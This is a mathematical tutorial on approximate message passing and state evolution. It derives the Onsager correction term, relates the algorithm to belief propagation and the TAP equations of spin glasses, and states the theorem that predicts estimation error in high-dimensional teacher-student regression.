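# Approximate message passing and state evolution: predicting how well high-dimensional estimators recover hidden weights

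## Overlap with a hidden weight vector

Approximate message passing (AMP) is a family of iterative algorithms that estimate a weight vector, a long list of unknown numbers, from measurements that each mix all of those numbers at random. It grew out of the statistical physics of disordered materials, and researchers now use it in signal processing, statistics and the theory of neural networks. AMP is unusual in that its accuracy can be predicted without running it. A recursion on a few numbers, called state evolution, gives the quality of the estimate at every step, and the prediction becomes exact as the problem grows. Theorists use AMP and state evolution to work out how much data a learning task needs and how much of the information in that data a fast algorithm can extract.

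### The teacher-student model

Judging an estimate requires a true answer to compare it with, so the theory starts from an artificial learning problem whose answer is fixed in advance. In a *teacher-student model*, a "teacher" draws a weight vector $w^*$ with $d$ entries, draws $n$ random inputs, and labels each input by a rule that depends on $w^*$. The learner, called the "student", must recover $w^*$ from the inputs and labels.

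*Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a review by Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala, traces the teacher-student set-up to work on the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The review also describes a practical advantage of the set-up. Statisticians have long argued over how to choose a prior, the distribution that describes beliefs about the unknowns before any data arrive. In a teacher-student model the prior is known, because the teacher drew the weights from a known distribution. Real data come with no teacher, and the review treats the model as a simplified version of the general situation.

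Most of the theory concerns one class of labelling rules. In a *generalised linear model* each label depends on the input only through a single weighted sum:

$$z_\mu = \sum_{i=1}^d X_{\mu i}\, w^*_i, \qquad y_\mu \sim P_{\rm out}(\,\cdot\,|\,z_\mu), \qquad \mu = 1,\dots,n.$$

Row $\mu$ of the data matrix $X$ is the $\mu$-th input, and $P_{\rm out}$ is the output rule, which may be nonlinear or noisy. The entries of $X$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/d$. With this scaling, $z_\mu$ has variance $|w^*|^2/d$, so its size stays moderate as $d$ grows.

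Three output rules recur throughout the subject. With *linear* outputs, $y = z$ plus Gaussian noise, the task is ordinary regression, or compressed sensing if most entries of $w^*$ are zero. With *sign* outputs, $y = \mathrm{sign}(z)$, the task is the perceptron, where a label shows which side of a plane the input lies on but not how far away it is. With *absolute-value* outputs, $y = |z|$, the label gives the size of $z$ but not its sign. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) describes this last case as a real-valued analogue of phase retrieval, a problem that arises in X-ray crystallography because the instruments measure only a signal's amplitude. In this case $w^*$ and $-w^*$ produce exactly the same labels, which matters below.

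How much data is enough depends on $n$ relative to $d$. Suppose every weight and every label is $+1$ or $-1$. The weights then hold $d$ bits and the labels carry at most $n$, so no method, however slow, can recover all the weights when $n < d$. The theory therefore lets $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ held fixed, which is called the *proportional limit*. Classical statistics instead sends $n$ to infinity at fixed $d$, and there a sensible estimate converges to the truth. In the proportional limit there are only $\alpha$ labels per unknown weight, and the estimate usually ends up somewhere between perfect and useless.

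### Overlap, self-overlap and the two kinds of error

Let $w$ be any estimate of $w^*$. Three numbers describe how the two vectors sit relative to each other:

$$m = \frac{w\cdot w^*}{d}, \qquad q = \frac{|w|^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{|w^*|^2}{d}.$$

The first is the *overlap* and the second is the *self-overlap*; $\rho$ depends only on the teacher. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) notes that physicists call such quantities order parameters and statisticians call them summary statistics. The errors people care about depend on the $2d$ coordinates only through these three numbers.

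The mean squared error per weight takes one line, by expanding the square:

$$\frac{|w - w^*|^2}{d} = \rho - 2m + q.$$

The estimate $w = 0$ has $m = q = 0$ and error $\rho$, which is the benchmark for having learned nothing.

Prediction error takes a little more work. Suppose the true rule is $\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot w^*)$ and the learner predicts $\mathrm{sign}(x \cdot w)$ on a new input $x$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$. Because $x$ played no part in producing $w$, the pair $(x\cdot w^*,\, x\cdot w)$ is jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\rho$ and $q$, and covariance $m$. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, integrate this two-dimensional Gaussian over the region where the signs agree. There is also a geometric route, which *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes. Only the projection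 of $x$ onto the plane containing $w$ and $w^*$ affects either sign, and the direction of that projection is uniform over the circle. Each weight vector splits the circle into two halves, along the line perpendicular to it. If the angle between $w$ and $w^*$ is $\theta$, the two splits differ on two opposite wedges of angle $\theta$ each, out of a full turn of $2\pi$. The probability of disagreement is therefore $2\theta/2\pi$, and since $\cos\theta = m/\sqrt{q\rho}$,

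$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot w) \neq \mathrm{sign}(x\cdot w^*)\big] = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{m}{\sqrt{q\rho}}.$$

A normalised overlap $m/\sqrt{q\rho}$ of 0 gives an error of one half, the same as random guessing. The error is one third at an overlap of 0.5, about 14% at 0.9, and 4.5% at 0.99. The arccosine is steep near 1, so small gains in overlap there reduce the error substantially.

Doubling $w$ leaves every predicted sign unchanged but can change the squared error. For example, the estimate $w = 2w^*$ classifies perfectly but has squared error $\rho$, the same as $w = 0$. A theory therefore needs $m$ and $q$ separately to predict both the classification error and the squared error.

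The reduction to overlaps also holds in richer models. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) treats $k$ classes, where $m$ and $q$ become $k \times k$ matrices and the error depends only on those matrices. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) replaces the single weighted sum with a vector of weighted sums and recovers the arccosine formula when that vector has one entry.

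### One weight in Gaussian noise

The data mix all $d$ weights together, which makes the full problem hard to think about. There is a much simpler problem in which each weight comes with its own noisy reading, and a large part of the theory consists of showing that the hard problem behaves like many copies of the simple one. The *scalar Gaussian channel* is

$$R = w + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } 1/r,$$

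where $w$ is now a single number with a known prior $P_0$, and $r$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A large $r$ means a clean reading. The estimate that minimises the average squared error is the posterior mean, the average of $w$ over its distribution given $R$:

$$\eta(R) = \mathbb{E}[w\,|\,R] = \frac{\int w\, P_0(w)\, e^{-r(R-w)^2/2}\,dw}{\int P_0(w)\, e^{-r(R-w)^2/2}\,dw}.$$

In AMP, a *denoiser* is a function that turns a noisy reading into a better estimate. When the prior is known, the best denoiser is the posterior mean. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, by Guo, Shamai and Verdú, derives it for two priors that give it very different shapes, in a scaling that differs from the one used here by a factor of $\sqrt r$.

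*Gaussian prior.* Let $w$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The exponent in the posterior is $-w^2/2 - r(R-w)^2/2$. Completing the square gives a Gaussian with variance $1/(1+r)$ and mean

$$\eta(R) = \frac{r}{1+r}\,R.$$

The denoiser shrinks the reading $R$ towards zero by multiplying it by $r/(1+r)$. Since $\mathbb{E}[wR] = 1$, its overlap with the truth is $\mathbb{E}[w\,\eta(R)] = r/(1+r)$. Its self-overlap is also $\big(\tfrac{r}{1+r}\big)^2\big(1+\tfrac1r\big) = r/(1+r)$. With $\rho = 1$, the squared error is $1 - 2\tfrac{r}{1+r} + \tfrac{r}{1+r} = 1/(1+r)$.

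*Prior on $+1$ and $-1$.* Let $w$ take either value with probability one half. Both values have the same square, so the only part of the exponent that distinguishes them is $rRw$. The posterior weights are proportional to $e^{rR}$ and $e^{-rR}$, and their average is

$$\eta(R) = \frac{e^{rR} - e^{-rR}}{e^{rR} + e^{-rR}} = \tanh(rR).$$

The estimate is close to $\pm 1$ when the reading is far from zero and close to zero when the reading is. If the true weight is $+1$, then $rR = r + \sqrt{r}\,Z$ with $Z$ a standard Gaussian, and the case $-1$ is symmetric. The overlap is therefore $\mathbb{E}\tanh(r + \sqrt r\, Z)$, which has no closed form but is easy to compute numerically. It is about 0.55 at $r = 1$ and 0.93 at $r = 4$, compared with 0.50 and 0.80 for the Gaussian prior.

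The binary prior does better because the Gaussian prior is the worst case at a given variance. The linear estimate $rR/(1+r)$ has squared error $1/(1+r)$ for every prior with mean 0 and variance 1, since that error depends only on the mean and variance. The posterior mean is at least as good as any other estimate, and it equals the linear estimate when the prior is Gaussian.

### The Bayes-optimal setting

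The same idea applies to the full problem. Given the data, Bayes' rule assigns each candidate weight vector the posterior probability

$$P(w\,|\,X,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^d P_0(w_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^n P_{\rm out}\big(y_\mu \,|\, x_\mu\cdot w\big),$$

where $x_\mu$ is row $\mu$ of $X$ and $Z$ is the normalising constant. In the *Bayes-optimal setting* the learner uses the same $P_0$ and $P_{\rm out}$ as the teacher, and lacks only $w^*$ itself. No estimate then has a smaller expected squared error than the posterior mean $\hat w = \mathbb{E}[w^*\,|\,X,y]$. Writing it down is easy. Computing it directly means integrating over $d$ dimensions, which is out of reach for large $d$, and AMP is an attempt to reach the same answer cheaply.

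In both scalar examples the best estimate has an overlap equal to its self-overlap. This holds throughout the Bayes-optimal setting, and the proof is short. Once the data are fixed, $\hat w$ is a fixed vector, and the average of $w^*$ given the data is $\hat w$ by definition. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat w\cdot w^* \,\big|\, X,y\big] = \hat w\cdot \hat w.$$

Averaging over the data and dividing by $d$ gives $m = q$.

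This is the simplest case of the *Nishimori identity*, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori. Barbier and colleagues prove the general version by observing that drawing the weights first and then the labels produces the same joint distribution as drawing the labels first and then the weights from the posterior. A fresh posterior sample can therefore replace $w^*$ in any average. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the model, so it also applies beyond linear regression. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) relies on it for multi-layer networks, and *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) for a quantum perceptron. The identity equates averages, but in the proportional limit the overlaps of Bayes-optimal inference stop fluctuating from one data set to the next, so the equality also holds for a single large data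 set.

With $m = q$, the squared error becomes $\rho - q$ and the sign-classification error becomes $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{q/\rho}$. Barbier and colleagues note that, for the perceptron, the sign of $x\cdot\hat w$ is the best possible prediction of a new label.

The identity also gives the difference in error between the posterior mean and a single random sample from the posterior. The sample has self-overlap $\rho$, like the teacher, and overlap $q$ with $w^*$, so its squared error is $2(\rho - q)$, exactly double that of the posterior mean. Its classification error is $\frac1\pi\arccos(q/\rho)$. If $q/\rho = 1/2$, the sample mislabels one input in three and the mean mislabels one in four. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) uses this pair of error formulas, one for a typical solution and one for the Bayesian average, to analyze the perceptron.

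When the output is symmetric, as in $y = |z|$, and the prior treats $w$ and $-w$ alike, the posterior mean is exactly zero for any data, because $w^*$ and $-w^*$ are equally probable under the posterior and cancel. Barbier and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the absolute value of the overlap between $w^*$ and a posterior sample, and by measuring error on the matrix $w^* w^{*\top}$, which is the same for both signs.

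The second, which Loureiro warns about, is that the identity fails as soon as the learner's assumptions differ from the teacher's. In the scalar channel, for example, a learner who ignores the noise and reports $R$ itself as the estimate has $m = 1$ and $q = 1 + 1/r$. The squared error is $1/r$, which for $r < 1$ is worse than answering zero every time. Outside the Bayes-optimal setting, $m$ and $q$ need separate equations.

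### Why reusing the data is a problem

Consider linear outputs without noise, $y = Xw^*$, and a starting guess $w^0$ chosen before seeing the data. A natural first move is to compare the labels with the predictions and push the mismatch back through the matrix:

$$R = w^0 + \frac1\alpha X^\top(y - Xw^0) = w^* + \Big(\frac1\alpha X^\top X - I\Big)(w^* - w^0).$$

Each coordinate of the last term is a sum of about $d$ small random contributions with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. Each coordinate of $R$ is therefore the true weight plus Gaussian noise of a common variance. This reduces the high-dimensional problem to $d$ copies of the scalar channel, and applying the denoiser to each coordinate gives an improved estimate $w^1$.

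The central limit argument fails when the algorithm repeats the step with $w^1$ in place of $w^0$. Because $w^1$ is a function of $X$, the error $w^* - w^1$ depends on the entries of $X^\top X$ that multiply it, so the terms in each sum are no longer independent. The errors then generally stop behaving like fresh Gaussian noise. Similarly, the arccosine formula holds for a new input but not for the inputs used to compute $w$.

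Using fresh data at every step would keep the data independent of the current estimate, but splitting $n$ samples across $T$ steps leaves each step with only $\alpha/T$ labels per weight. AMP instead uses the whole matrix at every step and subtracts a correction, the Onsager term, that cancels the effect of the dependence.

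## Approximate message passing and its correction term

The Onsager term is easiest to see in an iteration with no labels and no hidden weights, only a random matrix that gets used more than once. Let $A$ be a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix whose entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Let $f$ be a smooth function that acts on each coordinate separately. Start from a vector $x^0$ chosen without looking at $A$, and repeat

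$$x^{t+1} = A f(x^t).$$

### Two steps with the same matrix

At the first step, each coordinate $x^1_i = \sum_j A_{ij} f(x^0_j)$ is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with variance $\frac1d\sum_j f(x^0_j)^2$.

The second step is $x^2_i = \sum_j A_{ij} f(x^1_j)$. Here $x^1_j$ already contains the entry $A_{ji}$, which is the same number as $A_{ij}$. Separating that piece from the rest gives

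$$x^1_j = \tilde x^1_j + A_{ij} f(x^0_i), \qquad \tilde x^1_j = \sum_{k\neq i} A_{jk} f(x^0_k).$$

The separated piece has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so a first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ around $\tilde x^1_j$ is accurate for large $d$:

$$x^2_i \approx \sum_j A_{ij} f(\tilde x^1_j) + f(x^0_i)\sum_j A_{ij}^2 f'(\tilde x^1_j).$$

In the first sum, $\tilde x^1_j$ does not involve row $i$ of $A$, so the sum is Gaussian, just as it would be if $A$ were a fresh matrix. The second sum has $d$ terms of size about $1/d$. The squares $A_{ij}^2$ are all positive, so the randomness of $A$ does not make these terms cancel, and the sum settles at the average of $f'$ over the coordinates. The second iterate is therefore fresh Gaussian noise plus a multiple of $f(x^0)$, and the multiple is the mean of $f'$. AMP subtracts exactly that:

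$$x^{t+1} = A f(x^t) - b_t f(x^{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d f'(x^t_i).$$

The subtracted term is the *Onsager term*.

Take $f(x) = x$, so that $b_t = 1$, and let $|x^0|^2/d = 1$. If every step used a fresh matrix, $|x^t|^2/d$ would stay at 1. With the same matrix at every step and no correction, it takes the values 1, 2, 5 and 14 over the first four steps. The corrected iteration $x^{t+1} = Ax^t - x^{t-1}$ keeps it at 1.

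One subtraction per step is enough, even though coordinate $i$ can also influence itself along longer routes, such as through $j$ and then $k$. Each of these routes contributes a product $A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}$ of size $d^{-3/2}$ with a random sign. There are about $d^2$ of them, so their sum is of order $1/\sqrt d$, which vanishes as $d$ grows. Contributions from routes that double back do not cancel, but the corrections at earlier steps have already removed them.

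In some applications, $f$ must depend on several past iterates. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) gives the general recursion, which has one correction term for each earlier iterate. The coefficient of each term is the average partial derivative of $f$ with respect to that iterate.

### AMP for linear regression

The same idea works for the rectangular data matrix $X$ of the teacher-student model. Let $y = Xw^* + {}$Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. Starting from $w^0 = 0$ and $v^{-1} = 0$, each step of AMP consists of three lines:

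$$v^t = y - Xw^t + b_t\, v^{t-1}, \qquad b_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \eta_{t-1}'(R^{t-1}_i),$$

$$R^t = w^t + \frac1\alpha X^\top v^t,$$

$$w^{t+1} = \eta_t(R^t).$$

The first line adds the Onsager term to the residual $y - Xw^t$. The other two lines are the single step of the previous section, which multiplies by $X^\top$ to get a noisy reading $R^t_i$ of each weight and then applies the denoiser $\eta_t$. At the first step $b_0 = 0$, so the central limit argument already covers the reading.

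To see why this is the right correction, follow one label, $y_\mu$. Its previous residual $v^{t-1}_\mu$ contributed $\frac1\alpha X_{\mu i} v^{t-1}_\mu$ to the reading of weight $i$. The denoiser passed that on, multiplied by its slope $\eta'_{t-1}(R^{t-1}_i)$. When the new estimate then predicts label $\mu$, the contributions come back multiplied by $X_{\mu i}$ a second time, and

$$\sum_i X_{\mu i}\cdot \frac1\alpha X_{\mu i}\, v^{t-1}_\mu\, \eta'_{t-1}(R^{t-1}_i) \approx b_t\, v^{t-1}_\mu.$$

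The estimate $w^t$ has already been adjusted towards the label $y_\mu$, so the plain residual $y_\mu - (Xw^t)_\mu$ understates the estimate's error. Adding $b_t v^{t-1}_\mu$ corrects for this. The correction term is positive here and negative in the symmetric case only because $Xw^t$ enters the residual with a minus sign.

Schniter's *A Simple Derivation of AMP and Its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation* carries out this expansion in full for a matrix whose entries have equal size and random sign. It splits the error $R^t - w^*$ into three parts. Two of them, the label noise and the remaining error in the other weights, are sums of many independent terms and look Gaussian. The third contains $v^{t-1}_\mu$ multiplied by the matrix entries that helped to produce it, and has no simple description in general. The Onsager term makes this third part vanish. The argument is heuristic because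 it treats a matrix entry as independent of quantities from which only the entry's direct contribution has been removed. Bayati and Montanari (2010) gave the proof for Gaussian matrices in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*.

When $\eta$ is the posterior mean of a weight given its reading, as is common, the slope that determines $b_t$ equals the posterior variance divided by the variance of the noise in the reading. Zou and Yang (2022) prove this identity in a footnote of *A Concise Tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*. For weights of $\pm1$, for example, $\eta(R) = \tanh(rR)$ has slope $r(1-\tanh^2(rR))$, which is $r$ times the variance of a $\pm1$ variable with mean $\tanh(rR)$. The correction is therefore large while the weights are uncertain relative to the noise, and it shrinks as they become certain.

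The denoiser also depends on the noise level of its input. Schniter shows that the mean square of the corrected residual, which the algorithm already computes, estimates this level. In the scaling used here, the variance of the noise in $R^t$ is about $|v^t|^2/(\alpha n)$. Each step requires one multiplication by $X$ and one by $X^\top$, the same as a step of gradient descent on the squared error.

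### The same algorithm without the correction

AMP got its name in compressed sensing, where there are fewer labels than weights but most weights are zero. The standard method there, *basis pursuit*, picks the solution of $Xw = y$ with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |w_i|$. This is a convex problem, and standard software solves it, but too slowly for large applications such as magnetic resonance imaging. Practitioners therefore turned to *iterative soft thresholding*:

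$$R^t = w^t + \frac1\alpha X^\top(y - Xw^t), \qquad w^{t+1} = \eta(R^t;\theta_t),$$

where $\eta(R;\theta)$ sets a reading to zero if it lies between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and otherwise moves it towards zero by $\theta$. (Versions used in practice often multiply the residual by a smaller step size.) This is AMP with $b_t = 0$. The missing term would be easy to compute. The slope of the soft threshold is 1 where a weight survives and 0 where it does not, so $b_t$ is the number of nonzero weights in the current estimate divided by the number of labels.

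Soft thresholding is a sensible denoiser when the prior is unknown. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (Montanari, 2010) gives a formula for its worst-case error in the scalar channel when at least a given fraction of the weights are zero. If 10% are nonzero and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a threshold of $1.14\sigma$ keeps the mean squared error below about $0.33\sigma^2$, whatever the values of the nonzero weights.

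Plain iterative thresholding depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Maleki and Donoho, 2009) set the threshold at each iteration to a multiple of the estimated noise level, on the working assumption that the noise is Gaussian, and searched for the best multiple and step size. The test problems had 800 weights and covered a grid of 900 combinations of label count and sparsity, with 100 random problems at each point and 300 iterations per run. The study took more than 90 million reconstructions and a month on 38 servers. Even with the best settings, thresholding needed noticeably sparser weights than basis pursuit to succeed from the same number of labels.

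David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari then added the Onsager term, which takes one extra vector addition per step. Their experiments in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) used 1,000 weights and 1,000 iterations, and for each value of $\alpha$ they looked for the sparsity at which recovery starts to fail. AMP's boundary coincided with that of basis pursuit, which requires more computation, while the boundary of iterative soft thresholding lay well below both. With 500 labels and 1,000 weights, basis pursuit recovers $w^*$ exactly up to about 193 nonzero weights of random sign.

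Zou and Yang measured convergence speed on a noisy version of the problem with 512 labels, 1,024 weights, about 5% of them nonzero, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels. AMP converged in 18 iterations, compared with 235 for plain iterative soft thresholding and 108 for a version with momentum. After five iterations, the error in the readings closely matched a Gaussian distribution with the correction, but departed visibly from one without it.

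All three algorithms in that test reach the same answer, which at first sight sits badly with the 2009 result that AMP recovers weights where soft thresholding fails. The reason they agree is a short calculation. At a fixed point of AMP the residual satisfies $v = y - Xw + bv$, so $v = (y-Xw)/(1-b)$. Putting this into the other two lines shows that $w$ minimises

$$\tfrac12|y-Xw|^2 + \lambda\sum_i|w_i|, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,\theta\,(1-b).$$

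This is the LASSO, the usual form of sparse regression when labels are noisy. Soft thresholding with a fixed threshold also converges to a LASSO solution, with penalty $\alpha\theta$. So for a fixed penalty, the Onsager term changes the iterates and the threshold that corresponds to the penalty, but not the final estimate. Exact recovery from noiseless labels is different because the threshold has to shrink towards zero as the estimate improves. The tuned rule shrinks it in step with an estimated noise level, which relies on the error being Gaussian, and without the Onsager term it is not.

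### A second derivation, from belief propagation

Donoho, Maleki and Montanari found the correction by starting from *belief propagation* rather than by expanding two steps of an iteration. Belief propagation is an algorithm for computing the posterior distribution of each unknown in a model with many of them. Montanari's 2026 survey traces it to Robert Gallager's work on error-correcting codes in the 1960s and its rediscovery in the 1980s for inference in graphical models.

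Belief propagation works on a graph. For linear regression, the graph has one node for each weight and one for each label, with a link wherever a label depends on a weight. The matrix $X$ has no zeros, so every weight is linked to every label. Each link carries two messages, both functions of the weight $w_i$. The message from weight $i$ to label $\mu$ is the current belief about $w_i$ based on the prior and all labels except $\mu$. The message from label $\mu$ to weight $i$ is the likelihood of each value of $w_i$ given $y_\mu$ and the current beliefs about the other weights. Each message leaves out the recipient's own information, so a label's evidence is not sent straight back to it.

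On a graph without loops this computes the posterior exactly, but the regression graph has many loops. The computation also seems infeasible, since there are $2nd$ messages and each is a function. In a conference paper with the same main title as the first, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) argue that the computation becomes feasible because the graph is dense. The derivation below follows theirs, with Gaussian noise on the labels and a general prior.

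Consider first the message from label $\mu$ to weight $i$. The label equals $X_{\mu i}w_i$ plus noise plus $\sum_{j\ne i}X_{\mu j}w_j$. That last sum has about $d$ small terms, and belief propagation treats the other weights as independent, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. Write $w_{j\to\mu}$ for the mean of the belief that weight $j$ sends to label $\mu$, and $V$ for the average variance of those beliefs. The message is then Gaussian in $w_i$, and all that matters about it is the residual with weight $i$ left out,

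$$v_{\mu\to i} = y_\mu - \sum_{j\neq i} X_{\mu j}\, w_{j\to\mu},$$

which has variance $\Delta + V$ around $X_{\mu i}w_i$. Donoho and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by a constant times $1/\sqrt d$.

Weight $i$ multiplies the messages from all labels except $\mu$. A product of Gaussians is Gaussian, and completing the square gives

$$R_{i\to\mu} = \frac1\alpha\sum_{\nu\neq\mu} X_{\nu i}\,v_{\nu\to i}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{\Delta+V}, \qquad w_{i\to\mu} = \eta(R_{i\to\mu}).$$

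This is again the scalar Gaussian channel, with reading $R_{i\to\mu}$ and signal-to-noise ratio $r$, and $\eta$ is the posterior mean. The messages are now numbers instead of functions, but there are still $2nd$ of them.

The last step uses the fact that the messages leaving one node are nearly identical. What weight $i$ sends to label $\mu$ leaves out one term among $n$, so it differs from the overall estimate $w_i = \eta(R_i)$, which leaves out nothing, by something of order $1/\sqrt d$. Taylor's theorem gives the difference:

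$$w_{i\to\mu} \approx w_i - \frac1\alpha X_{\mu i}\, v_\mu\, \eta'(R_i).$$

It would be wrong to drop the small term. Each label adds up $d$ of them, each multiplied by another factor of $X_{\mu i}$, and the squares $X_{\mu i}^2$ do not cancel. Let $v_\mu = y_\mu - \sum_j X_{\mu j}w_{j\to\mu}$ be the residual with no weight left out. Substituting the expansion and restoring the iteration numbers produces

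$$v^t_\mu = y_\mu - \sum_j X_{\mu j}w^t_j + \frac1\alpha\, v^{t-1}_\mu\cdot\frac1d\sum_j \eta'(R^{t-1}_j),$$

which is the first line of AMP, Onsager term included. The residual carries the index $t-1$ because the estimates at step $t$ came from messages sent one step earlier.

The second line follows in the same way. Since $v_{\mu\to i} \approx v_\mu + X_{\mu i}w_i$, the reading is $R_i = \frac1\alpha\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}v_\mu + \frac1\alpha\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}^2\,w_i$. The sum of squares is close to $\alpha$, so $R = w + \frac1\alpha X^\top v$. With 1,000 labels and 2,000 weights, each iteration now uses 3,000 numbers instead of four million messages.

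For basis pursuit, Donoho and colleagues run the same argument with a prior proportional to $e^{-\beta|w|}$ and let $\beta$ go to infinity. The posterior then concentrates on the basis pursuit solution, and the posterior mean becomes the soft threshold. The derivation also gives a rule for updating the threshold, so the user has nothing to tune. Coding theorists already used belief propagation routinely, but they know the prior exactly. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (2010) presents the soft threshold as a way to do without that knowledge.

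This derivation explains where the algorithm came from better than it explains why the algorithm works. Donoho and colleagues point out that they control the approximation only over a single step, and that errors negligible at each step could in principle build up over several. Schniter adds that belief propagation is generally suboptimal on graphs with loops, which makes it odd that a simplified version should be optimal. He also finds that the derivation gives little insight into why large random matrices matter. The first derivation explains this better, because it shows that the randomness is needed to make the signs cancel everywhere except in the one sum of squares.

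### Spin glasses

The correction is older than the algorithm. In 1977 the physicists David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer studied the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of a *spin glass*, a disordered magnet. The model has $d$ spins, each $+1$ or $-1$, and every pair interacts with a random strength $A_{ij}$. Let $s_i$ be the average value of spin $i$, $\beta$ the inverse temperature and $h$ an external magnetic field. The naive calculation gives each spin the average field of all the others, $s_i = \tanh(h + \beta\sum_j A_{ij}s_j)$, and it is wrong for this model. Spin $i$ tilts its neighbours, and part of the field that the neighbours exert on spin $i$ is only this tilt coming back. Thouless, Anderson and Palmer subtracted it:

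$$s_i = \tanh\Big(h + \beta\sum_j A_{ij}s_j - \beta^2(1-q)\,s_i\Big), \qquad q = \frac1d\sum_j s_j^2.$$

These are the TAP equations. The subtracted term is named after Lars Onsager, who made a similar correction for polar liquids in the 1930s. It matches the general formula from the two-step expansion because $f(x) = \tanh(h+\beta x)$ has average slope $\beta(1-q)$.

The TAP equations describe an equilibrium but do not by themselves give a procedure for reaching it. According to Donoho and colleagues, few people tried to use them as an algorithm. Yoshiyuki Kabashima did so in 2003 for *multiuser detection* in mobile telephony. Many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies, each multiplying its bits by its own random code, and the receiver has to separate them. This is linear regression with weights of $\pm1$, where column $i$ of $X$ is the code of user $i$. Kabashima used belief propagation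 to derive an iterative detector that needs little computation. Zou and Yang regard it as the first AMP algorithm, although the name came six years later.

Erwin Bolthausen, a probabilist, contributed a rigorous treatment. *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations* (2012) studies the recursion

$$s^{k+1} = \tanh\big(h + \beta A s^k - \beta^2(1-q)\,s^{k-1}\big),$$

with $q$ fixed in advance at its limiting value. The detail that matters is the index on the last term. The TAP equations leave open which iterate to use there, and the returning influence comes from two steps back, so the correction has to multiply $s^{k-1}$. For $h > 0$, Bolthausen proved that the iterates settle down as long as the temperature is above a known boundary, the Almeida-Thouless line, and that strictly above it the gap between successive iterates shrinks geometrically.

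*AMP algorithms and Stein's method* (2023) notes that the scheme cannot handle $h = 0$ and that its correction does not match the original derivation of the TAP equations. It was also unclear at first whether the scheme converged to the true vector of average spins or just to some solution of the equations. Chen and Tang (2020), in *On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations*, proved that it converges to the true vector whenever the overlap between two independent spin configurations concentrates around a single value, uniformly over small changes in the model's parameters.

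To prove his theorem, Bolthausen conditions at each step on everything the iteration has revealed about $A$ so far and works out how much of the matrix is still random. Bayati and Montanari used this technique to prove that AMP's readings are the true weights plus Gaussian noise.

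## State evolution

When $d$ is large, the readings $R^t$ in AMP for linear regression behave like the true weights plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\tau_t^2$. State evolution computes $\tau_t^2$ from only the prior, the noise level and the ratio $\alpha$.

### The theorem

Bayati and Montanari prove this under the following assumptions, given here in the scaling where the entries of $X$ have variance $1/d$:

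- The entries of $X$ are independent Gaussians, and $n/d$ tends to $\alpha$ as the dimension grows.
- The histogram of the true weights settles down to a fixed distribution $P_0$, and their mean square converges to that of $P_0$. The weights need not be random.
- The label noise has independent entries with mean zero and variance $\Delta$.
- Every denoiser $\eta_t$ acts on each coordinate separately and is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

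Let $W$ be a draw from $P_0$ and $Z$ an independent standard Gaussian. Then for every fixed step $t$ and every suitable function $\psi$ of two numbers,

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \psi(R^t_i, w^*_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\,\psi(W+\tau_t Z,\; W)$$

as $d \to \infty$, with probability one. A suitable function is one that is continuous and grows no faster than a square, with slopes that grow at most linearly. (Faster growth is fine if higher moments of the weights and the noise also converge.)

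The left-hand side is an average over the coordinates of one run on one data set, and the right-hand side does not average over data sets either. The *empirical distribution* of the pairs $(R^t_i, w^*_i)$ puts mass $1/d$ on each of the $d$ pairs. By the theorem, it converges to the distribution of $(W+\tau_t Z, W)$, so averages over the pairs approach the corresponding expectations.

Since $w^{t+1}_i = \eta_t(R^t_i)$, one choice of $\psi$ gives each quantity of interest. Taking $\psi(R,w) = \eta_t(R)\,w$ gives the overlap, and $\psi(R,w) = \eta_t(R)^2$ gives the self-overlap:

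$$m_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\eta_t(W+\tau_t Z)\big], \qquad q_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta_t(W+\tau_t Z)^2\big].$$

The same method predicts any other error that averages over coordinates, such as the mean absolute error. If the weights are $\pm1$, the fraction of readings with the wrong sign tends to the probability that $Z$ exceeds $1/\tau_t$, which is 2.3% when $\tau_t^2 = 0.25$. The function being averaged here is discontinuous because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the sign is wrong, but continuous functions bound it above and below as tightly as needed, so the limit still holds.

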